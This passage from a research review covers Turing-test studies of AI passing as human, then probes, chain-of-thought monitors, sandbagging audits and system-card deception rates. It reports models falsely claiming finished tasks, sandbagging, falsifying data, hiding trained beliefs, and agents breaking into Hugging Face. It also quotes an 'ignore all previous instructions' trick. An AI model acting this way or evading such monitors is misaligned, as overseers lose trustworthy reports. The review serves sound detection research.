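*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants, did not find that people could do better than chance. These studies averaged about 134 people each, which may be too few to reveal a slight ability to tell the difference. Accuracy was above 50% in only two studies of text. In one, Hungarian readers judged stories in their own language. In the other, women who knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time.

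The table lists the main results for text in order of publication. *ArguGPT* (2023), a study of AI-written essays, is the source for the number of judges in the two earliest experiments. Guessing would score 50% in every row.

| Published | Model | Text | Judges | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Small model, deliberately worsened | News, about 200 words | 80 | 86 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | News, about 200 words | 80 | 55 |
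| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | News, about 200 words | 80 | 52 |
| 2021 | GPT-2 with extra training | News | Crowd workers | 73.6 |
| 2021 | GPT-2 | Stories and other short texts | 780 for both models | 57.9 |
| 2021 | GPT-3 | Stories and other short texts | 780 for both models | 49.9 |
| 2023 | Language models of the time | Online profiles | 4,600 | 50–52 |
| 2026 | Six models, including GPT-4o | News | 1,054 | About chance |

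### Chatting with one partner

Programs that imitate people in conversation are much older than GPT-2. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, followed simple rules, such as turning a person's statement into a question. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition that ran from 1990 to 2020, tested whether programs could convince expert judges that they were human, and none won the main prize.

The largest test with language models was Human or Not, an online game from 2023. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that over 1.5 million people played. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

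Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, pointed out several weaknesses in that game. Each message had a 20-second limit, and players had to show that they were human while they questioned their partner. The bots also didn't include a simple program such as ELIZA, so nobody could tell whether the players were paying attention.

Jones and Bergen ran their own public test and analysed 4,730 games, in which judges had five minutes and only asked questions. Judges took real people for human 66% of the time, ELIZA 22% and GPT-3.5, with its best prompt, 20%. GPT-4's results ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on its prompt. The best prompt was an instruction to be young, a little sassy, bad at maths and careless with spelling. In the first version of the paper, months earlier, the best result for the same model had been 41%.

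Judges also became more accurate as they played more games, which affects the comparison between prompts. Of the 855 games with the best prompt, 709 were a judge's first. In the other 146, GPT-4 passed for human only about 43% of the time. Another GPT-4 prompt scored 31% overall, but most of its judges had played before, and it scored 43% in first games. In first games alone, the difference between the two prompts is eight points, compared with 19 overall.

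The next experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), avoided this problem by assigning 500 people to groups at random and letting each play once. Judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. The GPT-3.5 result is odd because an earlier version of the model, with an earlier version of the same prompt, had passed in only 14% of 28 games in the public test. The experimental conditions seem to have made more difference than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

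A year later the paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), reported a new experiment that gave GPT-4o the same prompt and used undergraduates as judges. The students took GPT-4o for human in 77% of games and each other for human in 71%.

In the experiment where the AI had a 54% pass rate, judges accepted real people as human significantly more often, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. A pass rate near 50% therefore doesn't show that judges were guessing. To measure how well they detect AI, we need both the share of AIs they caught and the share of people they wrongly accused. The last column averages judges' accuracy on AIs and on people, so guessing gives 50% even if a judge favours one answer.

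| Test | Partner | AIs caught (%) | People accused (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Not, 2023 | Several models | 60 | 27 | 66.5 |
| Public test, 2023 | ELIZA | 78 | 34 | 72 |
| | GPT-3.5, best prompt | 80 | 34 | 73 |
| | GPT-4, best prompt | 50 | 34 | 58 |
| Randomised test, 2024 | ELIZA | 78 | 33 | 72.5 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 33 | 58.5 |
| | GPT-4 | 46 | 33 | 56.5 |
| Undergraduates, 2025 | GPT-4o | 23 | 29 | 47 |

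On this measure, GPT-4o was the first model that judges couldn't distinguish from people. GPT-4 was still slightly worse than a real person at seeming human.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Turing's own version of the test is harder for the machine, because the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and can compare them. Jones and Bergen (2026) note in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that judges in earlier tests of this kind identified older language models, including versions of GPT-4, more than 90% of the time.

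Jones and Bergen ran five-minute tests with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, then a 15-minute test with 205 more people. Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and gave them the rules, recent news and the goal of convincing the judge. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

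| Machine | Time (minutes) | With persona (%) | Without persona (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 | 73 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 5 | 56 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | Not tested | 21 |
| ELIZA | 5 | | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 59 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 15 | 56 | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 15 | | 17 |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges correctly identified the human only 27% of the time, which is far worse than guessing. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time, so they evidently noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and people but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as Jakesch's participants did with grammar. The judges received no feedback between rounds, so they could not discover their mistake.

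Without the persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI, so this result doesn't mean that ELIZA was convincing.

The basic prompt gave GPT-4.5 a goal but no method, and the model usually failed. A person had to supply the plan, in the form of a persona. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. If a future model can write its own persona, it could go from failing this test to passing it without getting any better at chatting.

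The undergraduates were better judges than the people recruited online. They chose Llama over the real person in 45% of games, compared with 65% for the online group, though most of them still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student. They could ask about slang or places to eat on campus, and they asked more questions about logic and maths. But they were more accurate with almost every strategy, so their choice of questions can't fully explain why they did better.

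GPT-5 did less well than GPT-4.5, although it is newer. The difference may come from the longer conversations or from the persona, which Jones and Bergen chose after trying out several prompts and models, including GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. They used GPT-5 only because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and such withdrawals make it hard to continue a series of this kind.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, a language the researchers had expected a model to struggle with. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With only 36 games, the measured rate could easily be 16 percentage points from the true rate, so the result is consistent with those from English tests but adds little precision.

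### How long detection took to disappear

The next table estimates how quickly people lost the ability to recognise AI in each contest. It measures the time from the release of the last model that people could recognise to the release of the first one that they couldn't. It covers OpenAI's main general-purpose models and leaves out cheaper versions and separate reasoning models.

| Task | Last model detected | First model at chance | Time between | Releases later |
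|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading short texts | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 15 months | 1 |
| Chatting with one partner | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 18 months | 2 |
| Comparing a machine with a person | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 23 months | 2 |
| The same, without a persona | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | None so far | | |

Each gap is shorter than two years, but the figures are rough. The first could be shorter, since OpenAI didn't release the full GPT-2 until November 2019. The second depends on using the 2023 result for GPT-3.5, because in the 2024 result GPT-3.5 was already almost as hard to recognise as GPT-4. The third falls to 16 months if models from other companies count, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and people's accuracy at recognising it was also at chance. Weaker prompts for the older models may also explain part of the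 change in that row.

These gaps cover only the end of a period of more than half a century, beginning in the 1960s, when chatbots usually failed to pass for human. Those decades gave people little protection when the period ended, because experience with failed systems helps only if the systems that later succeed resemble them. What judges learned from ELIZA's stilted replies didn't help them recognise GPT-4o, which works very differently and makes different mistakes.

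The rapid change at the end doesn't show that the models improved suddenly either, because gradual improvement can flip a yes-or-no verdict, as it could in the burglar tests.

### More words and more time

Longer texts should be easier to identify, because each passage gives the reader another chance to notice something. Suppose a reader guesses right about 55% of the time on one 200-word passage, and that each further passage by the same author gives an independent clue of the same quality. If the reader goes with the majority of her guesses, her accuracy grows with length:

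| Passages | Words | Accuracy if each clue is right 55% of the time | Accuracy if each clue is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 55% | 45% |
| 25 | 5,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 20,000 | 84% | 16% |

The last column applies to a reader whose cues are misleading, as they were in Jakesch's experiments. Extra text makes her more certain and more often wrong. Real clues are also not independent, because an author who avoids typing errors on page one will probably avoid them on page two. More text therefore helps less than it does in the table, and it helps only readers who know what to look for.

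This may explain why the evidence on length is mixed. *Language Model Behavior* cites research in which people recognised longer machine-written texts more easily. It also describes a test in which graduate students in AI had to find where a human text ended and the model's continuation began. They found it 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real online discussions with ones that GPT-4o or Llama 3 had written. They did best with discussions of eight posts, but were close to chance with 16. The researchers suggest that people lose focus in a long thread.

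Giving judges 15 minutes of conversation instead of five did not help them recognise Llama. They chose it as the human in 56% of games at both lengths, although the 15-minute games contained nearly three times as many messages. Within the five-minute test, judges who talked for longer did recognise Llama more often, but they could end a game whenever they liked, so those who continued may simply have been more careful. None of the experiments in this series used conversations lasting hours or weeks, which would be closer to how a confidence trickster works.

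How the judge uses the time seems to matter more. Most judges made small talk, which worked badly. Those who typed nonsense or told the partner to "ignore all previous instructions" were the most accurate. Such tricks may confuse a model, but few judges used them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges who can't ask questions do worse. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that people who read transcripts of earlier Turing tests were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations.

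Speech also carries cues that are missing from text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. Listeners took human speakers for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but took no system for human more than 38% of the time in either language. In spoken conversation, at least, people could still usually tell humans from AI, although they had already lost that ability in short written chats.

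### Readers who can tell

The best evidence that people can still recognise AI text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025). They found that people who use language models for writing every day could identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. These readers could also point to the particular features that gave it away.

A second study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), looked for the upper limit of people's ability to recognise AI-written text. Its 19 annotators judged texts from 16 collections, in nine languages and on nine kinds of subject matter, and were right 87.6% of the time on average. The machine texts tended to be less concrete and less varied than the human ones, and to miss cultural nuances.

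If five such annotators judged each text independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In a set of 1,000 texts, 100 of them written by a model, the panel would wrongly flag about 14 human texts, compared with about 112 for a single annotator, assuming annotators were equally accurate on human and model text. The improvement would be smaller if the annotators tended to make the same mistakes.

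These results seem to conflict with those of the Turing tests. Knowledge of language models predicted accuracy in Jones and Bergen's public test in 2023, but not in the randomised test a year later, and neither knowledge nor frequent chatbot use predicted it consistently in the three-party tests. There are several possible reasons. Someone may chat with a bot every day without studying its prose as a writer or editor would. An article also contains more evidence than a few messages of at most 300 characters. And the chat models were given a persona that wrote badly, which removed the polish that a practised reader might recognise.

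If people learn to recognise AI-written text through months of daily writing with a model, a short course may not teach them the skill. This would fit the small gains in Clark's experiment and in *TURING* (2026), where judges improved by only 0.1% to 0.2% with practice. Two automated tools in that study reached 88%, well above the human judges.

It isn't clear whether skilled readers can still recognise text from the newest models. Russell's readers worked with texts from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same test with the leading models of autumn 2026. People who write with these models every day may keep up, because they see each new release and can learn its habits. But anyone who can describe those habits can also tell a model to avoid them. In the study that measured the 87.6%, explaining the differences to models in a prompt partly closed the gap in over half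 of the cases.

Researchers could settle the matter fairly cheaply by keeping a panel of skilled readers and testing them on texts from each new model, some written with the panel's published cues in the prompt. The difference between the readers' scores on texts written with and without the cues would show how much of their skill remains when the model is given those cues.

### Passing as human compared with other deceptions

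"The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told Dolan. The test meets this report's definition of deception, since the model's goal is to make the judge believe something false. Deception is also unusually easy to measure in this test, because one verdict measures both detectability and effectiveness. If the judge decides that the partner is human, the deception has gone unnoticed and has worked. For this one deception, the results come close to showing when the stage of detectable but unsuccessful attempts ended.

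These studies provide much less evidence about when the stage began, because the researchers told the models to deceive. GPT-4's lie to the CAPTCHA worker shows that a model can pose as a person without being told to lie, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

The text experiments are further from deception. GPT-3 did not claim to be human when it completed a news article, and nobody gave it the goal of misleading readers. An AI-written article may also be accurate and a human-written one full of lies, so a reader who correctly identifies the author still has to check the facts. Readers who identify the author no better than chance may still be able to spot a false claim about something they know.

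Unlike all of these judges, engineers who oversee a model already know that they are dealing with an AI, so the rapid improvement in passing as human doesn't help a model deceive them. To mislead them, a model would have to lie about its goals, its abilities or what it had done, and skill at imitating slang and typing errors would hardly help with that.

The Turing tests are more relevant to how developers should test for those lies. Judges took GPT-4o for the human in 21% of games when it had a basic prompt. They took it for human in 77% when it had a persona, although that was a different and easier kind of test. A developer who had tried only the basic prompt would have concluded that people could still recognise the model, when someone with a better prompt could already fool them. To estimate when a window closes, testers should therefore use the strongest instructions they can find,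 and give very little weight to a model's failure to fool people with weak instructions.

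## Automated detectors of deception

Automated detectors may catch deception that people miss, which would prolong the stage at which deception can be detected but does not yet succeed, for any developer who runs them. The three main kinds are models that judge text, probes that measure a model's activations, and monitors that read its chain of thought.

### Models that judge text

A model that judges text has the same evidence as a human reader. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for verbal signs of deception in 150 games of Werewolf that 12 models played in Chinese. Special roles affect what players say, so the researchers mainly compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, using 3,185 statements.

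They counted words in 12 categories, adjusting for the length of each statement and the model that wrote it. Werewolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers, so a detector can't simply look for confidence or hesitation. The clearest difference was in emotional emphasis, but it came almost entirely from the word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence") and disappeared when that word was excluded. Even with *tai* included, a random werewolf statement would score higher than a random villager statement only about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

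Five language models then guessed the speaker's side from a single statement, after seeing two labelled examples from each side. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simple trained classifier separated werewolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier separated ordinary villagers from players with special jobs on their own side with 89.8% accuracy. A high score in this game may therefore only mean that a classifier recognises a player's job. Cui and colleagues also didn't check whether any statement was true, although a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken.

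A small model trained to judge text can do as well as a much larger one. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on annotated discussions from Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority sabotages the group's missions. On 25 games kept out of training, their best version did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and matched Claude Opus 5.5. Language models wrote nearly all the dialogue in the collection from a list of 37 tactics, so the detector may have partly learned how those models write deceptive characters. More encouragingly, every trained version also beat the untrained model on 20 games played by people.

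### How a probe works

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained their probes on Phi-4 as follows:

1. They collected contrasting examples. In one set, the model saw the same questions and answers with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest.
2. They ran the model on each example and recorded its activations after layer 20 of 40, for the last ten tokens (words or parts of words). Each token gave 5,120 numbers.
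3. They fitted a weight to each of the 5,120 numbers, so that the weighted sum was high for dishonest examples and low for honest ones.
4. They tested the probe on the fifth of the examples that they had kept out of training.
5. They tested it on material of a different kind, including the Among Us games.

If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's estimate is

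probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

This takes very little computing, because the model has already produced h in the course of writing its answer.

The probe that scored 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying in Among Us was trained on examples unrelated to the game, which makes the result impressive. However, the deception labels were very closely correlated with being an impostor, and each impostor's instructions stated its role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their detectors may partly have responded to words associated with the two roles.

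The probes did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, without an instruction about honesty. The researchers think this is because a model that processes a wrong answer isn't trying to be dishonest. If they are right, the failure is reassuring, since a deception detector shouldn't flag honest mistakes. Detecting deception did not enable the researchers to stop it. When they adjusted features related to honesty inside Llama 3.3, its impostors either played on as before or began to hallucinate.

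### Lies on request and lies from training

Most of these examples come from models that were told to lie or given a role that required it, but developers would most like to catch lies that a model has learned to tell in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether the same detectors work on both kinds of lie. It compares a monitor that reads the chain of thought with two probes and a questionnaire. For the questionnaire, the researchers ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and look for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

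In a test of lies told on request, 31 open-weight models were prompted to answer trivia questions wrongly. Each model was given only questions it could answer correctly. All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71.

To test the detectors on lies that come from training, they trained 13 models to keep secrets. One model treats the user as a woman but doesn't admit it. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms, but when asked whether the user is male or female, it says it has no information. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

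| Detector | Lies on request | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of this drop comes from where the researchers set the threshold for an alarm. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it fell less, to 0.75 for both probes. The probes still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer separated the two well.

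Cooney and colleagues also report that earlier probes and the unrelated-questions method performed close to chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies that models were asked or trained to tell. When they repeated another 2025 study, whose probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, they found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

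### More examples and larger models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results from probes by training them on more varied examples. Their dataset contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations include a statement that the model should know is false. In most, somebody asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply is either true or false. The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from a weighted sum like the one above to a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once.

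The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks, some of which had secret instructions to do a second task. In two collections of such tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gap was wider at thresholds that gave 1% false alarms. After the secret task began, one probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, did by reading the same actions. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data itself, so every detector would probably do somewhat worse in real use.

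They also tried eight models with hidden goals, seven of them made by Cooney's team. Two of these models can deny the same goal in the same words, one lying and the other telling the truth, so a reader can't tell from the denial alone which is lying. In one such pair, a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC for recognising false denials was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

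Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not believe it has this habit when asked about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the habit. Cooney's team found that on 94% of new maths questions, such models reasoned about underperforming, so they evidently have the belief while doing maths, though perhaps not while answering questions about themselves.

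The eighth model creates a similar difficulty. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, and the probe caught 94% of those denials with 2% false alarms. The model behaves normally with customers on a free account, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials there, perhaps because it has no such goal to hide in that role. A developer who ran the probe only on free accounts would have found almost nothing, and the same could happen with any goal that is active only in situations the developer doesn't test.

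The probes may also add less than their scores suggest. For each denial, the researchers measured how likely the model was to admit, when asked, that it had not answered truthfully. That simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the most elaborate probe.

Almost every probe was more accurate on larger models within the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families. Together with Cooney's results on 31 models, this suggests that lies are easier to detect from the activations of more capable models, although people find those models' output harder to judge. As with evaluation awareness, comparing sizes within a family doesn't show whether the trend holds across generations. Cooney's comparison mixes size with generation and covers only lies told on request. It also omits the leading commercial models, because outsiders can't record their activations. Cooney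 and colleagues mention an earlier test in which similar probes performed poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What the labels mark

A detector learns to find whatever its labels mark, and few of these labels mark lies that a model chose to tell.

| Study | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Being a werewolf |
| Saad and colleagues | Belonging to the hidden minority |
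| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | Another model's judgment, closely correlated with being an impostor |
| Cooney and colleagues, lies on request | A prompt to lie about something the model knows |
| Cooney and colleagues, lies from training | Denying a belief that appears in the chain of thought |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, training data | A statement that the model should know is false |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, agents | Steps towards a secret task that the agent had instructions to do |

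Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider the lack of trustworthy examples of deception the main obstacle to progress. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part without intending to mislead anybody. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. And a model trained to say false things may do so by reflex. They compare the last case to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be planning to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, reflex is the better explanation.

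Researchers can run the same check on a model by changing what the victim knows and seeing whether the deception changes to match. Hagendorff did this with double bluffs, and ChatGPT mostly failed to adapt. Reflexive lies can still do harm, but a detector that has only caught reflexive lies may not work on planned deception, such as a treacherous turn.

Hollinsworth's team avoided the problem of intention by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. Their probes therefore aren't designed to catch true but misleading statements, such as Mary's answer about Valentino.

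### Reading the chain of thought

The monitor in Cooney's experiment was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's reasoning and answer and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying. With a balanced accuracy of 0.82, it was by far the best detector of lies from training. But the setup favored the monitor, because the researchers had discarded any example in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the secret belief, and nobody had told the models to keep that belief out of their reasoning.

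Developers can't count on that in future models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people are less able to detect its misbehaviour by monitoring it. Probes and action monitors don't need written reasoning, so they could become more important if this decline continues.

### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real follows a simple formula. If a share r of cases is deceptive, and the detector catches a share d of them while flagging a share f of honest cases, then

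share of alarms that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

A hypothetical detector that catches 95% of deceptions and flags 1% of honest cases would be better than the corrected 73.2%. The table shows how it would perform on a million cases.

| Deception rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
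| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If one case in 10,000 is deceptive, only about one alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes each, checking all the alarms takes about 840 hours. A second detector with the same error rates would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many mistakes.

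How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. To stop every deception before it causes harm, she has to deal with all 10,094 alarms. But if she only wants to know whether her model deceives people, and to collect some examples, she can check a random 500. This would take about 42 hours and, if her reviewers recognise deception when they see it, give her about a 99% chance of finding at least one real case. A detector that is too unreliable to prevent harm may therefore still be good enough to preserve a stage at which deception can be detected but does not yet succeed.

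### An audit in which the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors against people trying to defeat them. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance that hides what a model can do. The researchers came from the AI Security Institute, the safety research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless they received a password. The other three were honest, though some had harmless quirks, such as switching between languages. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

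In the first round, the auditors had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote of Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the probes also reacted to harmless quirks, and the auditors didn't trust them enough.

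In the second round, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models further. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. With this method, the auditors identified Cedar as a sandbagger and got evidence that helped them clear one honest model, but they also withdrew their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. They finished with two of five verdicts correct, about what they would get by tossing a coin for each model. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time for this kind of training, the auditors would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another honest model.

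One team's attempt covered only five models, too few to give a reliable success rate. The sandbagging models had also learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it, so their chains of thought contained no plan to do so. Models that learn to sandbag on their own might be easier or harder to catch.

Extra training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because it sometimes improved the honest models' scores too. A developer who only wants to know what her models can do could give all of them this training before testing, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. She would get a more accurate measure of their abilities but might never learn that a model had been sandbagging.

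## Records from deployed systems

Developers also run automated detectors on conversations with real users, and some publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Unlike games and instructed tests, these records give some idea of how often models deceive people without being told to.

### Deception rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. For example, o3 sometimes said it had completed tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI ran a monitor over the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from its successor, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

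On a separate set of deceptive and honest conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deception. If both figures hold in real use, the true rates are the flagged rates times 0.81/0.84, or about 4.6% and 2.0%. But the share of correct flags depends on how common deception is. If the monitor still catches 84% of deception but wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, the true rates would be about 4.6% and 1.3%, and GPT-5's improvement would be larger than it looks.

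OpenAI also gave both models tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. The table shows how often each model responded deceptively, with the flagged rates from real conversations for comparison.

| Setting | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
| Web research with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87 | 9 |
| Real conversations | 4.8 | 2.1 |

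Deception fell three- to tenfold in the artificial tests, but only by about half in real conversations. A likely reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks much like those in the tests and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them, which is roughly the kind of training the optimists hope for.

The improvement was not steady. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2, slightly lower than GPT-5 and significantly lower than GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 must have been worse than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 was also more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts that required a specific form of answer, such as a single whole number, which left the model no way to say that it had no image. Even so, a fix that had looked very successful in August 2025 had partly stopped working by December.

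These percentages measure attempts that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, not how many users believed the false claims. Users usually have no reason to doubt a claim that the model ran a search, so many of these attempts may have succeeded even though OpenAI could detect them. OpenAI ran the monitor to estimate a rate, which helps it train the next model but doesn't help users who have already received false answers.

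### Why the series breaks off

OpenAI changed its method after reporting 4.8%, 2.1% and 1.6%, so its next results can't be compared directly with those figures to establish a trend. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations between users and GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It also added two kinds of deception to the list, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI used the results mainly to check that nothing had become much worse.

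OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used the same approach and found more of some kinds of deception than in GPT-5.4 and less of others. Fabricated facts seemed to increase, but OpenAI suspected that removing users' personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. The method itself also introduces errors, since GPT-5.4's deception rates when it rewrote its own replies differed from those in its real conversations.

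By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a different measure. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, once with GPT-5.6 Sol and once with Astra. A monitor looked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, and graded each case from 0 to 4. It gave a grade of 3 or higher to 73 of Sol's responses (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable. Sol's rate is about thirteen times the grade-3 rate of 0.01% that the GPT-5.5 card gives for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI changed the tasks and expanded the list of misbehaviours between the two cards. Some of the increase may still be real.

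Comparisons within a card are safer. A gap of 73 to 34 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relied on chains of thought, and Astra's are less revealing than Sol's. If both models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have had to miss about half of the cases in Astra that it would have caught in Sol. Two tests avoided this problem by examining the final answer. In these, Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as Astra, and failed to admit that its search tool was unavailable ten times as often.

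Apollo Research found an even larger difference. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo had only three days to test, and Astra often mentioned that it was being evaluated, so Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card, argues that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign, because good behaviour in tests would also precede a treacherous turn.

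Other developers' rates don't fill the gap. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as lying and measures it with the 1,000 questions of the MASK honesty test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* cites a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the company's coding model Grok Code Fast 1, above the company's own limit of 50%. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's 2.1% for GPT-5, which comes from ordinary conversations. xAI's own figures are also hard to track over time. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, reports results for a version of the test called "MASK-Rectified", and SpaceXAI corrected the MASK results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publication.

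### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations, which was a harsher test of detection. A break-in doesn't necessarily involve deception. But these cases show how long a developer can take to notice what its own models are doing, and a deceptive model would benefit from the same delay.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI published its first notice the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

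Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI realised only then that it was responsible for the attack.

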